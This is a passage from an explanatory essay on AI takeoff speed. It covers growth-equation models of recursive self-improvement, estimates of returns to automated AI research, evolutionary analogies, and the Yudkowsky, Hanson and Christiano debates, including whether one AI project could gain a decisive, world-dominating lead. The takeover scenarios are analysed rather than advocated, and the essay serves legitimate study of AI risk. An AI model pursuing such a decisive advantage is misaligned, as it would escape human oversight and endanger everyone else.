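In terms of the pile analogy, Chalmers's proportionality thesis means that *k* equals 1, because a smarter designer produces equally smarter designs. But "equally" could mean by the same number of points or by the same percentage. Suppose the first machine scores 100 and each later one scores 10 points more than the one before. After 50 rounds the score is 600. If each machine is instead 10% better, the score after 50 rounds is about 11,700. The thesis therefore allows a very wide range of outcomes, even without considering how long the rounds take.

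The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought time into the picture with a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom called the point where the system begins to supply most of it the "crossover".

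Suppose that after the crossover, effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, because a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

The formula's weakness is that nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. If progress slows while effort rises, recalcitrance has risen by Bostrom's definition. The formula is useful for organising a disagreement about takeoff, but it needs further assumptions to predict anything.

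### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of takeoff make those assumptions with some version of this equation:

*dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>*

*A* is the system's ability and *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the neutron count. The exponent *r* determines how the pace changes as ability rises. Doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement if *r* is 1, less than doubles it if *r* is below 1, and more than doubles it if *r* is above 1.

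Here is how *A* grows if it starts at 1 and *k* is also 1:

| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 30.4 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

With *r* at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops. With *r* at 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that *A* passes every finite level before time 5. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls such growth "singular". He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Some limit that the equation leaves out would prevent it, though perhaps only after *A* had risen very far.

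The three columns hardly differ at time 1, so someone who had measured *A* only up to then would need very accurate data to tell which column it was following.

The differences in Bostrom's recalcitrance are also small. With an exponent of 0.8, growth slows down, and recalcitrance has doubled by the time *A* has grown 32-fold. With an exponent of 1.2, growth runs to infinity, and recalcitrance has halved by the same point.

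Over any given period, *k* can matter more than the exponent *r*. If *r* is 0.8 and *k* is 5, *A* also reaches 3,125 at time 4. A takeoff could therefore be fast in calendar time even if returns diminished throughout.

### Where the exponent comes from

To work out *r*, many researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for technological progress in 1995:

*dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>*

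*L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is its productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate by 24% unless research labour increases. Growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers is fixed.

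Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, *C*, and that *A* measures how efficiently their software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* equals *C* times *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives *A* an exponent of

*r = 1 + λ − β*

When *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth accelerates, but swapping the two values lowers *r* to 0.8 and growth slows. The model predicts singular growth whenever *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

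This assumes that *λ* stays the same however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if a project has more useful tasks to do in parallel. If *λ* fell from 0.6 to 0.2 as AI researchers multiplied, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, even if ideas became no harder to find. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion.

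Ord makes a different objection, that the model describes an explosion of labour, because the number of AI workers grows but none of them gets smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more productive. But the model may also overestimate progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if quantity can always replace quality, enough first-year students would do better AI research than one of the field's leading researchers.

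### Estimates of the returns to research

The historical record gives a rough value for the ratio *λ/β*, but not for *λ* and *β* separately. This ratio, the research return, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. It passes 1 exactly when the exponent *r* does, but the two are different numbers. For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the research return is 1.5 and *r* is 1.2.

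Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the research return with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. The total never exceeds 8 months, so the model has a singularity there. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

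Eth and Davidson estimate the actual return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their broadest example covers algorithms of all kinds, whose efficiency on large problems rose by a median of 28% a year. The number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives a return of about 4. They warn that the assumptions behind this estimate are questionable, and put more weight on image recognition, where the research group Epoch estimated a return of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the estimate was 0.8.

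These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run. After allowing for them, Eth and Davidson guessed the return was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. That range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and they concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely".

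Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found estimates on both sides of 1. Their central figure was 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). They warned that the data on research effort and software progress were very imperfect, so even these ranges may be too narrow.

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is lower. Most earlier work measured the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers depends on the computing power needed to run a model. Tadepalli estimates that AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year on fixed tasks, while staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

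A second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI becomes able to do more kinds of research task. Otherwise, the tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest. Tadepalli measures this with the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, calculates for each AI model. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The central estimate for this second return is 3.45, far above the threshold, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

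When Tadepalli drew values for all the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

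What counts as research effort could also change the conclusion. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) averages growth in staff and computing power, weighted by spending. The total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If chips had half the weight in Tadepalli's calculation, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9, below the threshold.

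These estimates all concern AI software alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors in which research in one helps research in others and higher output funds more research. Growth can then become explosive even if the software feedback loop would die out on its own, as long as the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. That figure comes from one simple simulation based on recent trends, so it illustrates how sectors can reinforce one another but is weak evidence about dates.

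### Solomonoff's model and the length of a round

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing and training a better system before that system can start work. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, each round is a doubling of computer speed. People at first double the speed every two years, then AIs running on those computers take over the work. The AIs' first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. If the times keep halving, infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

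Suppose now that no doubling can take less than three months, because some step, such as a training run, can't go any faster.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished with no floor | Finished with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Second | 4 times | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Third | 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| Fourth | 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
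| Fifth | 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| Sixth | 64 times | Year 3.94 | Year 4.25 |

At year 4, the original model has no finite value, while the model with a floor has reached 32. The two models are identical until year 3.75, so nobody could discover the floor by watching progress up to then. Progress with the floor is still very fast, increasing 16-fold a year to reach 512 by year 5 and more than 500 million by year 10.

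Ord calls the time for one round of the self-improvement loop the generation time. His main result is that singular growth requires this time to shrink towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round brings a finite gain, so the total gain over that period is finite, however large the individual gains become.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without ability ever becoming infinite. Suppose each round of improvement takes a year, and ability rises 2-fold in the first, 4-fold in the second, 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. After four years, ability has risen about 33,000-fold and the average doubling time has fallen from twelve months to six weeks. But with one round a year, ability remains finite on every date. Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is rare in the continuous equation,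 but Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model includes the length of the rounds.

He proves that singular growth requires the lengths of all future rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up to an infinite amount. The gains don't have to grow from one round to the next. If the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, adding a single point in each one passes every finite score within a year.

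The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out in 1999 and 2003 how quickly the rounds have to shrink to produce a singularity. Suppose the first generation of machines takes a year to design the next. If the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This sum has no limit, so there is no singularity, but it grows so slowly that it takes about 12,367 rounds to fill ten years. If the *n*th generation is *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast, the rounds take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 years, so there is a singularity. Moravec found the dividing line only slightly above the first case, at a speed-up of roughly *n* log *n* with some further, even smaller factors. Solomonoff's exponential speed-up was therefore much faster than a singularity requires.

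Real generation times seem very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Using a better training method takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

Eth and Davidson thought training might cause only a delay. If software made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Repeating this would keep shortening the runs. Ord replies that training time would eventually reach some minimum, ending the singular phase. He thinks a plausible takeoff would start with exponential growth at a human pace, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

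A takeoff could still be fast. If AI research merely ran ten times as fast as it does with human researchers, the curve would keep its shape, but each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

The growth equation also requires a numerical measure of ability. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, from 2,000 to 2,400 to 2,800, but its odds against a fixed opponent rated 2,000 rise exponentially, from 1:1 to 10:1 to 100:1. Ord points out that researchers have described progress in computer chess as merely linear because they measured it in Elo, though the same games could also support describing it as exponential.

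The exponent *r* depends on the scale used to measure *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, *r* is 1, but the logarithm of *A* then grows linearly, so *r* is 0 on a logarithmic scale. An argument that intelligence has increasing or diminishing returns therefore means little without a stated scale. Estimates of the research return avoid some of this problem by measuring efficiency, where doubling means that the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. But these estimates leave out most of what people mean by intelligence.

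Many changes of scale do not remove a singularity. In the table for the growth equation, the column with *r* at 1.2 reaches 3,125 at time 4 and 312.5 million at time 4.9. The natural logarithms of those numbers are only about 8 and 20, but the logarithm also exceeds every finite value before time 5.

Growth that goes to infinity on one scale can reach a finite maximum on another. A system that makes one mistake in 10 tasks is right 90% of the time, and one that makes one mistake in 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time. If the number of tasks between mistakes went to infinity, the success rate would reach 100%. METR's time horizon is a little like this. An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at other things.

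### Does self-improvement have to flatline or explode?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that a process that can make significant progress on other things would either flatline or "FOOM", his slang for a very fast takeoff, when turned on itself. He considered anything in between, such as steady progress at a human pace, unlikely.

The growth equation gives this claim some support. Steady exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence, but growth can look steady for years when *r* is close to 1. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. The figures below show how long ten doublings, or a 1,000-fold improvement, would take from that starting rate with different research returns. Like Eth and Davidson's projections, they ignore duplicated effort.

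| Research return | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 510 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 5 years |
| 1.07 | Takes 4% less time | 4 years |
| 1.4 | Takes 18% less time | 2.4 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 1.7 years |

A return of 0.5 is close to a flatline. Returns between 0.8 and 1.4, where several of the central estimates lie, give a 1,000-fold improvement in two to twelve years. That is fast, but slow enough for people to watch it happen, and at a return of 0.8 it would be slower than recent progress. Much of the range that the data allow therefore falls between a flatline and an explosion, the middle ground that Yudkowsky considered unlikely. A minimum generation time widens this middle ground further by turning some explosions into steady growth.

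Yudkowsky's claim is more convincing as a point about pace. The equation doesn't tie *k* to the speed of human researchers, and AIs could think much faster and work in far greater numbers. Eth and Davidson guessed that once AI did all the research, the first doubling might take only a month or two. If it took six weeks, all the times in the table would shrink to a quarter of their length. Even with a return of 1.07, where growth is almost perfectly steady, a 1,000-fold improvement would then take about a year.

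The record so far doesn't fit Yudkowsky's prediction of either a flatline or an explosion very well. Eurisko did flatline, but METR found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days when it counted only from 2023. AI was doing more and more of the research in the later period, and progress sped up without exploding. This is only a partial test, because the process still depended much more on outside help than the one Yudkowsky was describing. People still did much of the work, and more than half of the gain came from extra computing power.

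## What evolution and the history of technology were taken to show about speed

When Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that self-improvement would either stall or explode, no self-improving AI had run long enough to settle the matter. Both sides therefore argued from other processes that had produced intelligence or technology, chiefly the evolution of the human brain, the growth of the world economy and the history of inventions such as the aeroplane.

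### What the fossil record can show

Yudkowsky uses human ancestry to test the idea that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took another 1.8 million. If the second step had needed ten times as much natural selection as the first, it would have taken 32 million years at a constant rate of selection.

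These are only named points in the fossil record, so the two steps may not be comparable. Yudkowsky admits the comparison is hard to make precise. He relies on brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech, which seem to him to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate.

Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour the smaller brain and the spare energy would go to something like the immune system. Human ancestors' brains instead grew about fourfold, so he infers that better design made extra brain tissue more valuable.

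Selection on brains may also have become more intense. If selection for intelligence was a thousand times as strong in the last 1.8 million years, progress could have been steady despite steeply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750. So if each improvement to the brain had brought far less benefit than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

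This limits how far the reproductive benefit can have fallen, but that benefit is different from the gain in ability. If people competed for mates by being slightly wittier than their neighbours, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this kind of sexual selection would weaken his case.

The evolutionary record may also be biased because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. Yudkowsky imagines lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, where a typical lock takes ten hours or a hundred. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on the others, so no one can tell from their times which was hardest. By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in evolution should be spaced widely across the Earth's history. Yudkowsky concludes that the few million years since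 *Australopithecus* are too short to contain such a step, though earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, could have been that unlikely.

Natural selection acted on brains from outside, and its strength did not depend on how intelligent they were. Yudkowsky then imagines a mind that improves itself, with effort that grows as its ability does. He concludes that such a mind "ought to go FOOM". But if the difficulty of improvement stays constant, this gives only exponential growth, as in Bostrom's formula. Fossils can't show whether an AI would take a day or a decade to make the same progress. Even if Yudkowsky reads them correctly, they are evidence against an early stall but provide little evidence about speed.

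He expected engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since it is hard to reach one through small steps that are each useful. He wrote that if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if reaching human level took another 90. AI has not followed the evolutionary order closely enough to test this. Language models could write essays and code while machines still struggled with physical tasks that *Homo erectus* could do.

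### Sources of sudden jumps

Yudkowsky also had to explain how a steady process could suddenly produce something as different as human civilisation. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the 2008 debate, he described three sources of such jumps, and elsewhere he added a fourth, recursion.

- **Cascade.** One development makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Yudkowsky guessed that something similar happened in human ancestors, with better models of other minds leading to self-awareness, then language, politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals.
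- **Cycle.** The same step repeats, and its output feeds back into it. His example is Fermi's pile, which needed 57 layers to sustain its reaction.
- **Insight.** One piece of knowledge makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did in physics. Evolution's nearest equivalent is the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make far more kinds of protein than existed when it first evolved.
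- **Recursion.** The process improves whatever is doing the improving. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a team of chip designers whose minds run on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed then takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model.

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to be less regular than a nuclear reaction, because an insight can start a cascade but repeating Newton's discovery would not make calculus twice as powerful. He thought the recursion example was useful mainly as an illustration, since he expected better mental design to matter more than faster chips.

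These categories are better at explaining jumps afterwards than at predicting them. Yudkowsky thought it very hard to predict what would cascade. One reader pointed out that Fermi could use theory to predict where the pile would become self-sustaining, and that in this debate Hanson was the one offering numbers. Another replied that Fermi's theory described a precise mechanism and made predictions he could test, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. Both criticisms are fair, since Yudkowsky described a mechanism but gave no numbers, and Hanson's numbers did not rest on a tested mechanism.

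### Is better intelligence computationally hard to find?

Eric Baum, who challenged the idea of strong self-improvement, also thought that creating intelligent software was "NP-hard". Every known method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem takes explosively more work as the problem gets larger. Checking every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices takes about a million tries, and 40 choices take about a trillion. Baum thought people made progress because millions or billions of brains each added small improvements to a shared culture, and that a single AI would have no quick substitute for that work.

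Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI only needs to find something better than what it has, though he agreed that finding the *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard and probably impossible to compute. If every useful form of intelligence were that hard to find, he argued, animals would have had no intelligence until evolution found the human brain by luck. He estimated that evolution could have searched 10<sup>44</sup> candidates, enough to try every combination of only about 146 yes-or-no choices. Evolution must therefore have reached the human brain by improving on earlier brains, which is called local search.

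He went too far when he added that improvements to NP-hard problems "don't add up". Finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns is NP-hard, but a program can start with a poor route, keep swapping sections and soon get close to the shortest. This helps his main argument, because it means an NP-hard problem can still allow a long run of improvements. But the early swaps usually save much more distance than the later ones.

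Justin Corwin, another member of the mailing list, raised the same concern about intelligence. Evolution may have been searching at the low end of possible designs, where nearly everything was inefficient and big gains were common. An AI that started from human-level designs might find the remaining gains much harder to achieve.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was possible but thought an AI would make an enormous leap before it reached the hard part. He expected plenty of room above human level because neurons are slow and most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also saw no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just after human level. That makes a sudden barrier there unlikely, but the difficulty could still rise gradually, enough to slow an AI down. Human evolution doesn't help settle this, because it contains no examples of designs above human level.

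Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. But Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. Its better algorithms avoided much of the search, though this doesn't show how many more such algorithms remain to be found.

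### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

Hanson thought the safest way to predict an unfamiliar event was to compare it with similar past events, which psychologists call taking the "outside view". For example, people predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be too optimistic, especially if they imagine the details. They do better by recalling when they finished last year.

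Hanson compared a possible takeoff with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which he linked to the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that world output had doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, and then about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another sixtyfold jump would cut the doubling time to three months. Using the earlier jumps as well, he predicted in 2008 that the next change would take a few years at most and lead to a doubling time of between a week and a month. This would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, but it would appear across the economy.

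Hanson's dates depended on how he read the record. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, put a switch to much faster growth about a century and a half away. Ten years later he thought a jump was perhaps already overdue.

Yudkowsky answered with an argument from economics called the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to lower unemployment by letting inflation rise, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern no longer held. Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour that produces the pattern.

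Yudkowsky argued that computing power had doubled every 18 months or so because the engineers responsible worked at human speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, a year of thought would take them 31 seconds. He saw no reason to expect their next generation of chips to take 18 months, though he allowed that factories and experiments would still cause delays.

Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and he wanted people to test them on familiar cases with plenty of evidence before applying them to a distant future. Yudkowsky conceded that his model gave only vague predictions, but objected that people who took the outside view kept choosing different comparisons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, Hanson used economic revolutions, and someone in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had a success rate of zero.

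| Method | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson extends past jumps in growth | World output starts doubling in weeks or months, after a change lasting a few years | A century without another jump, or AI far beyond human level while output stays on its old trend |
| Yudkowsky models the causes of progress | Progress in AI speeds up sharply once AIs do the research | AIs do nearly all the research for years and progress doesn't speed up |

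Yudkowsky warned that trends can break when their causes change. Economic history supports that warning, although he expected the growth trend to break upwards and it broke downwards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The times fall from 1,000 years to 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and then 15, for the doubling that ended in 1975. On that trend, the next doubling should have been shorter still, but it took 20 years, and the one after that took longer.

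### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff after Hanson. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He expected that earlier AI to transform the economy, so the world would already have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful AI arrived.

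Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than world output has ever grown. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 account of the dispute, he gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

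Christiano expected competition to produce less powerful AIs before one able to take over the world. If a company could raise money to build that AI, another could have made a fortune by raising half as much six months earlier to build one that would merely transform the world. By the same reasoning, he expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it. If an AI could take off in a day, one built years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the slower takeoff would have happened first.

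The leap from chimpanzees to humans looks like a serious counterexample. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful products and will constantly look for such improvements. The 2022 account compares chimpanzees to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to hire a sales department. Its sales would jump once it hired one, but few companies that care about profit would make that mistake.

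Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this argument in detail in a written exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that almost every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions had launched a year earlier.

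He thought Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case missed what the case shows about how minds can work. Evolution selected human ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also design nuclear reactors. A fairly small change to a brain must therefore be able to produce many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano can accept this and still expect AI companies to find weaker versions of the change first, but only if those versions exist. Ngo also criticised Christiano's explanation in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but working through the arguments moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

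Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear pile to discuss self-improvement, noting that a *k* of 0.999 differs hugely from one of 1.001. He said that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement may well come before a great one, but perhaps by only a month or an hour. He also doubted that investors would always find the right path early. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, many people were working on better ways to travel, but few were working on aeroplanes.

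Christiano replied that AI would start by speeding up human researchers. At some point people and AIs together would make progress twice as fast as people alone, and the next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three. He argued that AI could overtake human research as soon as it matched human speed, so he saw no reason for this to happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. This is a strong answer if AI can do part of a researcher's job. According to the 2022 account, it can, since junior researchers often do much of a laboratory's work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems.

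### Which view the record fits

AI's progress up to December 2026 fits Christiano's account better. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, until they greatly sped up programming. He considered Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, almost useless. By 2026, after many rounds of improvement, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Christiano also expected investment in AI to keep growing rapidly, possibly into the trillions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky called this picture "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Spending has since grown enormously, though it has not been shown to follow Christiano's whole path, and several companies now compete closely at the frontier.

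This counts against Yudkowsky less than it might, because he had ruled out very little. He expected jumps in coding ability, but he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who makes so few predictions can't claim that events have proved him right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did manage to agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano, who set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

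Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. If the bet were a fair test of their views on takeoff, someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But it was a poor test, because gradual progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

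The way the medal was won partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three at OpenAI started work only a few months before the contest, which is the kind of small, risky project that Yudkowsky expected to produce surprises. But Google reached the same score at the same time, as Christiano would expect in a field with so much investment.

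World output so far is consistent with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. It has not doubled in four years, but Christiano didn't predict that it would by 2026. Yudkowsky expected it to stay close to its old trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption would keep new technology from having much effect. He said designing a vaccine could already take a day, while getting permission to sell it took years.

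Christiano's test could also give a misleading answer. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until just before it dominated the economy. Suppose AI produces 1 unit of output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year. Total output in successive years is 101, 107, 122, 173 and 369. It more than doubles in the last year, after rising by only about 78% over the previous four years. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

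Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about what happens when AI can do AI research without people, which nobody has observed yet. Christiano would expect the pace of progress just before that point to be a good guide to the pace just after it, but Yudkowsky would not. He compares the change to the first nuclear reactor, whose behavior with 56 layers of uranium was a bad guide to its behavior with 57, when the chain reaction became self-sustaining.

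## One project or the whole economy: the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued more about where AI improvement would happen than about how suddenly, which was mostly the subject of Yudkowsky's later dispute with Christiano. A takeoff is "local" if one project or machine pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and "global" if the whole economy speeds up together.

A takeoff could be fast without being local. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's estimate that, after the next jump in growth, the world economy might grow a million-fold within two years of starting to double annually. Thousands of firms could share that growth. A takeoff could also be local and slow, for example if one government monopolised AI and drew ahead of everyone else over twenty years.

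Speed affects how much a lead matters, though. Suppose two projects improve along the same path, but one is three months ahead.

| Time in which ability doubles | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead is a modest commercial advantage when growth is slow, but it could be decisive with weekly doublings. Hanson recognized this, and the part of Yudkowsky's view he found hardest to accept was growth so fast that it would be over before other teams could catch up or react.

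*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008 and some later exchanges. Early in the debate, Hanson tried to quantify the disagreement. He gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

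Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to develop tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the best tools for itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He couldn't recall any small team that had suddenly gained power this way.

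Engelbart's group had come closest to trying it, and Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the group much. An effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use such tools.

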